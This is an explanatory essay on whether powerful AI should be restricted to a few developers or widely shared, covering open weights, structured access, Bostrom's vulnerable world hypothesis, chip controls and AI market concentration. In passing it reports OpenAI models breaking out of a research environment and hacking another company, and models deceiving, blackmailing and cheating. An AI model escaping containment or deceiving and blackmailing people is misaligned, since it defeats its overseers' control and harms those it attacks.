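# The arguments for centralising powerful AI and for widening access to it

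## What restricting or widening access to AI means

Only a small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, because training one takes many thousands of specialised chips and few organisations can afford it. But the trained system is a file that can be copied for almost nothing, so someone has to decide who else may use it, study it, change it or build another like it. Researchers, companies and governments have argued about that decision for more than a decade.

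Supporters of restriction argue that a few must keep or control powerful AI because wide access would lead to catastrophic harm. Supporters of wide access think concentrated control is the greater danger, and that many people must therefore be able to use, study and build AI. Both camps think AI is dangerous because it is powerful.

### The two arguments

In August 2026 David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former "AI czar", summarised the dispute. He wrote that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize". Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) traces the exchange to another investor, Gavin Baker of the hedge fund Atreides Management. Baker had said on *All-In*,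 a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, that according to people he trusted, Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said this.

After an Anthropic researcher called the story false, Baker thanked him for the correction and turned to what he considered the larger issue. He wrote that if AI may be dangerous, either regulation can put it in the hands of "a chosen few companies and politicians" or society can distribute it widely. Amodei quoted those words in his response and called the choice a false one. According to the Chinese text of Baker's reply in 瓦砾村夫 (2026), *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, Baker granted that both sides had reasonable arguments. He favoured wide distribution, partly because the more AIs exist, the better the odds that one of them shares his own values.

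Neither Sacks nor Baker set out the reasoning step by step. Written as premises and a conclusion, the case for restriction runs like this:

1. Whoever holds advanced AI can do great harm with it.
2. Among many holders some will be malicious or reckless, and one of them may be enough to cause a catastrophe.
3. A few holders, under supervision, are less dangerous than the many.
4. Therefore only a few should hold or control advanced AI.

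The case for wide access has the same shape:

1. Whoever holds advanced AI can do great harm with it.
2. A few who alone held it could dominate everyone else, and nobody outside would have the means to stop them.
3. Many holders, able to check one another, are less dangerous than the few.
4. Therefore many people should be able to use, study and build advanced AI.

People on both sides openly state the first premise. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubts that its institutions are mature enough for it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that more capable systems could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. He says the instinct to centralise access can seem reasonable to anyone who takes these risks seriously, but he thinks it is mistaken.

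A person can accept the second premise of both arguments. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) comes close to doing so when it says that advanced AI may increase the destructive capacity of both the most powerful people and the general population. The arguments conflict over premise 3, which in each is a comparison. Evidence that a chatbot could help a terrorist supports premise 2 of the case for restriction, but it cannot establish premise 3 without some estimate of the harm that a few unchecked holders would do. Likewise, examples of governments or companies abusing their control cannot establish premise 3 of the case for wider access without some estimate of the harm that wider access would do.

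Naam, a computer scientist and novelist who favours wide access, contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which the most trustworthy people build one supremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" future, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AIs. He uses history to choose between them. He argues that over-concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict access. This argument has some force against the fear of runaway AI but less against the fear of misuse, which has historical precedents. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which aimed to bring about the end of the world, attacked the Tokyo subway with a poisonous liquid, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The Singleton is also the most extreme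 form of restriction, and someone who wants to limit AI development to a dozen supervised developers may still fear leaving it to only one.

Both arguments, as written, assume that whoever holds the AI decides what it does, but that control can fail. Kahn reports that in July 2026 models belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control over an AI as a separate source of risk from malicious use. This risk also affects how many developers there should be, but arguing from it requires further premises about how often control fails and who could contain the failure.

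### Misuse from below and from above

Writers on AI risk distinguish bottom-up misuse, which is harm caused by members of the public, from top-down misuse, which is harm caused by the officials, executives or other elites who control a system. Those who favour restricting access are more concerned about bottom-up misuse, while those who favour wide access are more concerned about top-down misuse.

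Bottom-up misuse can happen without bad intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that wants to release an AI system with biological skills because it would speed up research and perhaps save lives. Other teams think the risk is too great, but the first team can release it anyway, and everyone must then live with the consequences, which could include an engineered pathogen. When many groups hold such systems independently, the least cautious may determine the outcome.

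Top-down misuse includes much more than coups. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expect the automated analysis of mass-collected data and the production of targeted propaganda to matter most in authoritarian states. A private firm could misuse AI in similar ways. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the machine-learning group fast.ai, describes a company whose secret model stands between people and all the information they read or write. Such a company could shape people's beliefs and censor whatever it chose.

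How many people or organisations hold a model is only a rough guide to which kind of misuse to expect. A police force can run a freely downloadable model on citizens' messages, which is top-down misuse of a widely available system. A thief can steal a secret model, and Hendrycks and colleagues list both theft and accidental leaks among the risks developers face. Restricting access therefore prevents misuse by the public only while the restriction holds. For wide access to protect people against the powerful, the models the public gets must be capable enough to make a difference.

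### Four things that can be centralised

*taxi driver*, mtslive's newsletter essay on the Baker exchange, calls the choice between distributing and centralising "a little black and white". It points out that the United States has decided firearms are too dangerous to centralise and also too dangerous to distribute. Private citizens there may own guns, but some people and some types of gun are excluded. AI also allows such mixtures, because a company or government can centralise at least four different things.

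Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, and other people can use the model only through a service the developer controls. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, mainly specialised chips in data centres. It cannot be downloaded, so a student who copies the weights of a very large model still has to find the hardware to run it.

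Permission to use a model depends on accounts, contracts and sometimes government licences. A company can let a billion people use a model without sharing its weights with any of them.

Authority over the rules is the power to decide what developers must test, which uses to forbid and who may grant exceptions. Where there is no law, as mtslive notes, the companies make these decisions themselves, alone or together.

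Policies rarely move all four in the same direction:

| Policy | Model weights | Compute | Permission to use | Authority over the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes a model's weights | Spread to anyone | No change | Spread to anyone with the hardware | The developer gives up most of its own |
| A developer sells a closed model to the public | Stay with the developer | No change | Spread, on the developer's terms | Stays with the developer |
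| A government limits chip exports but allows open weights | No change | Centralised | No change | The government gains some |
| A government requires licences for foreign users of a closed model | Stay with the developer | No change | Centralised | The government gains some |
| A government passes a safety law that exempts smaller developers | No change | No change | No change | The government gains some, over the largest firms |

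The last three rows have counterparts in recent American policy. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants tighter controls on advanced chips going to authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In June 2026 the US government required a licence for any foreign national to use two of Anthropic's models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* treats that order as a demonstration of state power. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and Amodei cites the exemption as proof that regulation can burden the leading companies and favour their challengers.

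Sacks and Amodei are partly arguing about different columns of the table. Sacks attacks central authority. He calls a regulator for AI "a DMV", after the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues, and predicts that developers would wait in line to have models approved. He also expects regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. On his account, central authority leads to the rest, because only the largest developers could afford to comply, and they would end up with the weights and the permission. Amodei wants rules for frontier AI and says they can leave room for open weights. Whether central authority does centralise the other three columns is a question of fact, and Sacks assumes the answer when he uses the word "centralize".

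### The ladder of access

Access to a single model also comes in degrees. Access is most restricted when a model is secret, meaning that only the developer's own staff can use it. Kahn reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was still holding back a model called Astra, which posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. Outsiders cannot use a secret model directly or study it, while the developer gets its full benefit, including any help in building the next model.

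A developer can widen access a step by letting vetted partners use the model. These may be security firms that can use a dangerous ability for defence, or researchers who test the model before others get it. Anthropic did this with its Glasswing programme, and mtslive mentions a similarly slow release for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model.

The next rung is the public service, where anyone with an account can use the model through a website or a programming interface. Like the rung below, this is a form of structured access because rules set who may do what. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what people do with it and close accounts. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* compares this to "a small window into the full model" and gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, to which the public could type questions without having access to the model itself. Users also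 depend on terms that they do not set. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* complains of sudden rule changes by Anthropic, including compulsory 30-day retention of data from the use of one model.

On the fourth rung, the developer publishes the weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes open-weight models as systems that people can download, run, modify and build on. They can also remove the safeguards, and pgasawa states in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that no current method can enforce safeguards on weights after a broad release. The fourth rung therefore differs in kind from the three below it, because a developer can shut down a public service but can do nothing about copies of published weights.

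At the most open level, developers release the training data and code as well as the weights. Outsiders can then see how the developer made the model, check its claims and, if they have the compute, repeat the work. Few developers release this much. One reason, according to pgasawa, is that nobody knows whether truly open models will earn back their cost. People in the industry often call any model with downloadable weights "open source", even when its data and training code remain private.

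### How the dispute developed

OpenAI was founded on the idea of wide access. When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced it as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, they said that AI should be spread as broadly and evenly as possible. Musk argued at the time that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have overwhelming power. Baker takes much the same position eleven years later.

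The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined that idea in a 2017 paper on the strategic implications of openness in AI development. He separated openness about source code and science from openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals. He expected most kinds of openness to do good in the short term. In the longer term, he worried that if every laboratory could see what the others had, the race between them would tighten, and a leader that paused to make its system safe might lose its lead. This reason for restriction does not depend on terrorists or criminals. He was much less troubled by openness about safety techniques and goals.

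Misuse became a prominent concern in February 2018 with the report by Brundage and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. Its 26 authors included Amodei, then at OpenAI. They asked researchers to reconsider how openly they published, and suggested assessing risks before publication and licensing access from a central point, an early version of what companies now do with their paid services. They saw states as a threat as well as the public, and included state surveillance and propaganda among the dangers.

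OpenAI published a charter two months later in which it promised to avoid work that would "unduly concentrate power". According to Contrary Research's *The Openness of AI*, OpenAI researchers then published work in January 2020 on scaling laws, the measured patterns in how models improve with more compute and data. The company sought more compute, raised billions of dollars from Microsoft, and became steadily more closed, which angered many who had believed in its original aim. By this account, the need for money and chips drove the change at least as much as any argument about safety did.

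By 2023 the disagreement had become one about law. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by a group of researchers and company staff, proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and consider licensing their developers. The same year, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended restricting access to the most dangerous models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, predicted that such ideas would put frontier AI out of reach of all but a few companies and then protect those companies' dominance.

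In July 2026, Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, Axios reports. On 10 August, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a 6,500-word essay that named control by a single company or government as the biggest risk from AI, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Baker quoted from the essay in his reply to Anthropic a few days later.

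## The case for restricting powerful AI

Zuckerberg and Baker fear what one company or government could do with AI that nobody else has, whereas supporters of restriction fear that if enough people have a sufficiently destructive technology, one of them will eventually use it. Bostrom set out this second argument most fully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about inventions in general and uses AI as one of several examples.

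### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

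Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, before anyone knew how hard a bomb would be to make. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. In the scenario Bostrom calls "easy nukes", a battery, a piece of metal and some glass would have been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to drop the subject without telling them why. If a government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have speculated about the reason until some of them guessed it. After the first cities had been destroyed, the authorities might have tried to confiscate every battery and pane of glass. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic,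 many cities are still lost, and the survivors live with police raids, paid informers and execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials.

The hypothesis generalises from this story. If technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world works now, and it has three features:

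- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom sees little hope in changing people's motives. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would want to cause mass destruction, would cut the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how destructive such a weapon will be, and if one user could kill everyone, it makes little difference whether a thousand people want to or five hundred. Punishment does not deter people who are ready to die. Controlling the ingredients works when they are rare, like uranium, but not when they are common, like glass and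 batteries.

That leaves the other two features, weak policing and weak global governance. To stop every attempt at mass destruction, a state would need to watch its citizens closely enough to catch anyone who started preparing one. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI scans the recordings and passes suspicious ones to human officers. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A single state that declined to police its people could be the origin of a pandemic that killed billions, so the system would have to cover every country, which would require some form of global governance.

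Bostrom does not recommend building any of this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots and that a world government, once captured, might hold power permanently, and he leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. For now he suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories need not own synthesis machines. AI companies that keep their model weights private and sell access work in much the same way.

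### Lending ability to people who have only the motive

Bostrom's argument applies to AI only if AI enables people to cause mass destruction who could not do so before. Amodei gives a reason to expect this. Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and he thinks the two seldom occur in the same person. Somebody who could make and release a plague probably has a doctorate, a stable personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

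A sufficiently capable AI could give an expert's ability to someone who has only the motive to do harm. Amodei worries mainly about patient help over weeks or months, like the help a support technician gives a customer who keeps getting stuck, rather than about the facts a model might reveal. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. By early 2026 he thought models were nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

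Amodei also raises an objection that he considers better than the ones he usually hears, which is that people able to carry out a biological attack may not want to. An attack takes months of work, could infect the attacker, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He would bet against an attack occurring as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he calls this lack of motive "very flimsy protection", because only one person among millions has to develop the motive over several years.

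### The arithmetic of many holders

A short calculation shows how a tiny chance per person can become a large chance overall. Suppose that *n* people or organisations each hold a dangerous technology, and that each has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that a given holder does not cause one is 1 − *p*. If the holders are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

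1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance per holder | 10 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

If *p* is 0.1%, the risk is about 1% with ten holders and about 63% with a thousand. Each of the thousand would have to be about a hundred times safer to bring the risk down to 1%. Bostrom states more generally in a note that as the number of actors who could each do something alone increases, the probability that at least one does it approaches 100%.

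Nobody has measured *p* for advanced AI, so the table shows only how risk grows with the number of holders. It also assumes that holders act independently, so that knowing what one did would tell you nothing about what the others will do, but real holders are not independent. If they all run copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, they may all fail together or not at all, and the total risk could stay close to *p* however many of them there are. Holders can also stop one another, for instance by repairing software before an attacker gets to it, and supporters of wide access rely on this. But one holder's attack can also prompt others. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, the idea would be on everyone's mind.

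Giving every holder the same *p* also simplifies the problem, and it understates the danger. Suppose a thousand holders have an average risk of 0.05%. If they all carry that risk, the formula gives a 39% chance of catastrophe. If 999 are harmless and one has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the average is the same but the total risk is 50%. This favours screening, because excluding that one holder would remove the whole danger.

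Having fewer holders does not guarantee a lower risk, however. Three holders who each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would together pose a 27% risk, nearly three times that of a hundred holders at 0.1%. Anyone who uses the formula to argue for restriction also has to argue that power would not make the remaining holders much more dangerous than the people they replaced.

### The unilateralist's curse

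A large group can also do harm when nobody in it is malicious. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider agents who all want what is best for everyone and could each take a step that affects the others. They show that if each agent acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

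Suppose five laboratories have each built a model that would do slightly more harm than good if published. Each studies the question honestly but has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial. If any of them can publish alone, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 67%. If they decide by majority vote, the chance of publication is about 6%. When each can publish alone, the most optimistic laboratory decides for everybody, and if publication is a bad idea, that laboratory has made the biggest mistake.

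The EA Forum's entry on the curse gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example. Bostrom mentions a case closer to the dispute over AI. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb, although the Department of Energy went to court over it. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy itself helped the nuclear establishment carry on unchallenged. People who now favour open AI reason in much the same way. A government official would have said that Morland was gambling with everyone else's safety.

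To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. Groups could vote, talk before acting or defer to the others' judgement. But these rules carry their own risk, and one reply to the paper is titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Suppose the five laboratories had a model that would do more good than harm, and each had a 20% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If publication required all five to agree, the most pessimistic laboratory would decide for everybody, and there would be a 67% chance that the model was blocked.

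The arithmetic thus favours neither publishing nor withholding. Supporters of restriction can still argue that wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct than wrongly publishing one. A laboratory that withholds a model can publish it a year later, with the loss of a year's benefits, but it cannot take back a model it has published.

### Why open weights are the hard case

In June 2026, a US order on foreign users forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. The company disabled both for all customers on 12 June, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic objected that a narrow potential "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. About two weeks later, the US government allowed some "trusted" American firms to use Mythos again, according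 to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). DW reports that the government then lifted the controls on both models, about three weeks after imposing them.

Whether or not the order was justified, Anthropic was able to obey it because it had not published the model's weights. If it had, copies would already have been on computers around the world, and Anthropic would not have known where most of them were. It also could not have monitored how people used them, so it would not have noticed a user repeatedly asking about growing a virus. If researchers had found a jailbreak, Anthropic could have published a corrected version, but anyone could have kept using the old one.

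In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare the public release of weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction to publishing a "cookbook" for biological weapons. Although they treat AI as a matter of national security, they think such a release may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because a superpower is much less likely than a terrorist group to make and use a biological weapon. They also point out that people who have the weights can strengthen a model's dangerous skills as well as remove its safeguards. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to judge correctly both what its model can do now and what other people will be able to make it do for years to come.

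These arguments apply only to publishing dangerous models, and most models are not dangerous. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also mentions research, some of it by Anthropic, on training methods that might make released weights safer. If this research succeeds, developers would have less reason to recall released copies, though they still could not do so.

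### Many developers

The number of developers matters as well as the behaviour of users, because each developer may build a system that does not do what its makers want, a problem called misalignment. Amodei says that training an AI is more like growing something than building it, and that researchers have seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. He argues that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and say that one individual who released a capable agent without safeguards could cause a loss of control.

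Competition makes this problem worse, because each developer may also become less careful as the number of developers grows. Amodei says the filters that block help with biological weapons account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and a rival could save that money by leaving them out. States may race as well, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in such a race would accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI. For comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

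If five developers each took an independent 10% risk, their combined risk would be 41%. But developers use similar methods, and a misunderstanding they all shared would be as dangerous with one developer as with five. Cutting the number of developers from twenty to two would remove some reckless ones, but the remaining two might still race, especially if one were American and the other Chinese. This part of the argument supports minimum standards for all frontier developers more clearly than it supports limiting their number.

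### Forms of restriction, from mild to strong

Proposals for restricting powerful AI range from publishing test results to tracking every advanced chip in the world. Hardly any advocates of restriction propose that a single organisation should hold all advanced AI.

The mildest measures are laws that make companies disclose how they test their models and what risks they find. Amodei prefers to start there and add stricter rules as evidence accumulates. A stricter measure is to require tests before release, which would restrict access only to models that fail. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to check whether a model could help a non-expert make chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. They think governments must take part because much of the knowledge about such weapons is secret.

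Structured access restricts what people can do with a model after release. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, and build in a mechanism that interrupts its internal processing when that processing relates to weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some models with this mechanism withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass it before one succeeded. They also propose that companies check who their customers are, so that a virologist with a good reason could get help that an anonymous user could not. In the formula, these measures lower *p* while leaving *n* large.

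A developer can also limit a model to partners it has vetted. The best-known example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It had also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic gave access only to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

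The purpose was to give defenders time to repair the flaws before others gained similar abilities. Anthropic expected those abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. That figure does not show how many flaws had been repaired, and only repairs reduce the danger once others have the same ability.

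Glasswing also shows that a restriction can loosen over time. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider programme with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the current Mythos is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which the public can use. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while vetted security teams and life scientists can get Mythos. The public can therefore use the model without all of its abilities, and Anthropic, a private company, decides who gets the rest.

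Under a licensing system, the government would make that decision. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that traditional licences would suit AI, because good practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. They would rather make developers partly responsible by default when someone uses their systems to cause great harm, so that developers have a reason to keep improving their safeguards.

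Amodei wants something closer to a veto. In an essay published a few days before the June order, he wrote that government should have the power to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*). Gyges concludes that Anthropic asked for what then happened to it. Two days before Gyges wrote, Anthropic had announced that it was complying with the order. It said in the announcement that it supports such a power within a legal process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, and that the order did not meet this standard. That position is consistent with Amodei's proposal. But anyone who argues for giving a government this power has to consider how the government will use it, and in this case officials acted before any such process existed.

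Controls on chips are stronger still, because they limit who can build or run large models at all. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras. The chips could check their location by measuring how long signals take to reach them from known points, and switch off if they had been moved to a country where they weren't allowed. How well chip controls work in practice is disputed.

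These controls are one of three parts of the non-proliferation plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, along with protecting weights from theft and building safeguards into the models that the public uses. The plan also includes an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. It aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes one country having such AI alone, and argues that rivals would sabotage a national project that tried to achieve this. It does not ask companies to secure their weights against a superpower's spies, which it says would take years and drive away the many foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. It says the plan would buy time, during which governments could stockpile protective equipment and make power grids and water systems harder to attack.

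### What Anthropic asked for in July 2026

Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, although its opponents often describe it as wanting one. It said this in a statement published in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the statement, Amodei explains that his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army.

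Misuse by attackers and misaligned models come second. Amodei thinks open weights may well make these dangers worse, but he says that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He supports three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and other ways round the controls.
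- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, meaning the training of a model on another model's outputs. He says this can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, although they have fewer chips.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

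The testing would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, and would have to be global, including China, to be effective. Anthropic did not sign the industry letter but agrees with much of it, including that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. It rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and cites biology as the most likely exception.

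The statement does not say what should happen to a model that fails. If the government could block it, as Amodei proposed in June, mandatory testing might allow a closed model and forbid an open-weight model with the same dangerous skill. The developer of a closed model that had learned to design pathogens could add filters and try again, but the developer of an open-weight model could not rely on filters, because users could remove them. At the frontier, the rule could therefore come close to a ban on open weights, and Anthropic would gain from that because it sells closed models. Amodei says that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal. The rule could be right whatever his motives are, provided the tests measure real dangers.

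### The nuclear analogy

Supporters of restriction often compare AI with nuclear weapons, which have largely been restricted successfully. By 2018, 73 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, only nine states had nuclear weapons and nobody had used one in war again. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group had ever had one. Bostrom partly credits treaties and efforts against proliferation. Enemies also cooperated when it suited them both, as when the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that Washington and Beijing could likewise come to see securing AI chips as a shared interest.

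They argue that chips resemble uranium in the ways that matter. Both are physical, hard to make, and can be produced by only a few organisations. More uranium makes a bigger bomb, and more compute makes a more capable model. They put the correlation between the compute used on a model and its scores on standard tests at over 95%.

The comparison works much less well for the finished model, because weights, unlike uranium, can be copied many times and stolen without the owner losing them. The scarcity of chips matters while a developer is training a model, but afterwards anyone with the weights and enough hardware to run them can skip the training. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is also cheap and has no equivalent in nuclear physics. Amodei himself quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned that the dangerous technologies of this century, unlike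 nuclear weapons, would not need large facilities or rare raw materials. If Joy is right, a published model that could guide someone through making a plague would be more like Bostrom's glass and batteries than like enriched uranium.

Restricting a technology also does more harm when it is useful to everyone. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so restricting it deprives few people, but businesses, hospitals and schools use AI every day. A model that can be used to break into a bank's computers can also be used to find the weaknesses the bank needs to repair, whereas a warhead cannot protect a city from another warhead. Nuclear inspectors also know what they are looking for, while Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

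The nuclear record is also less reassuring about the states that had the bomb than about the effort to keep it from others. Non-proliferation kept the bomb from terrorists, but it left the two superpowers with 70,000 warheads at the peak. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that they had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, though other scholars think the risk was always very low. He treats this as a separate kind of vulnerability, in which a few powerful states have strong reasons to strike first, and keeping the weapons from everyone else does not remove it. It is also hard to establish how many people control the weapons. For much of the Cold War, American presidents had delegated launch authority several ranks down the chain of command. At one point during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three of the briefcases that controlled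 the Soviet arsenal.

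## The case for widening access

Supporters of wide access believe that AI will end up in a few hands even if nobody restricts it. Training a leading model is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, so the largest seller tends to have the lowest cost per customer. Its income, users and existing models help it build the next model. On this view, restrictions speed up a concentration already under way, and the few who end up controlling the technology may no longer depend on anybody else.

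### Economies of scale

A company that sells AI has two main kinds of cost. The fixed cost, *F*, covers the training of the model: chips, data, electricity and researchers. It is the same whether the model has one customer or a billion. The serving cost, *c*, is what the company spends on running the model for one unit sold, such as one finished task. If the company sells *q* units, its average cost per unit is

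*F*/*q* + *c*

Suppose *F* is $5 billion and *c* is $0.50. A company that sells 10 billion units has to recover $0.50 of training cost on each, so its average cost is $1.00. A rival that spends as much on training but sells only 1 billion units has to recover $5.00 on each, so its average cost is $5.50. If the larger company charges $1.50 per unit, it makes a profit of $5 billion, enough for another training run. The rival loses $4 billion at the same price.

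Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. The same model can plan a holiday and check computer code, so its owner can spread the training cost over many industries. They expected intense competition among less capable models, which cost less to train.

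The number of companies that can survive also depends on the size of the market. Suppose customers buy 11 billion units at $1.50 each, which leaves $11 billion after serving costs. That pays for two training runs at $5 billion each, but not three. If a competitive model comes to cost $10 billion, it pays for only one, unless sales have also doubled, in which case there is room for two again. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of their earlier paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. Spending on compute for frontier models had been roughly tripling every year, and by one estimate the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. By 2026, according to Konwinski, the full cost of a new frontier model had reached billions.

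No monopoly had formed by November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead in September 2023, but 14 months later sixteen developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, reached the top three within 17 months. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of serving the models.

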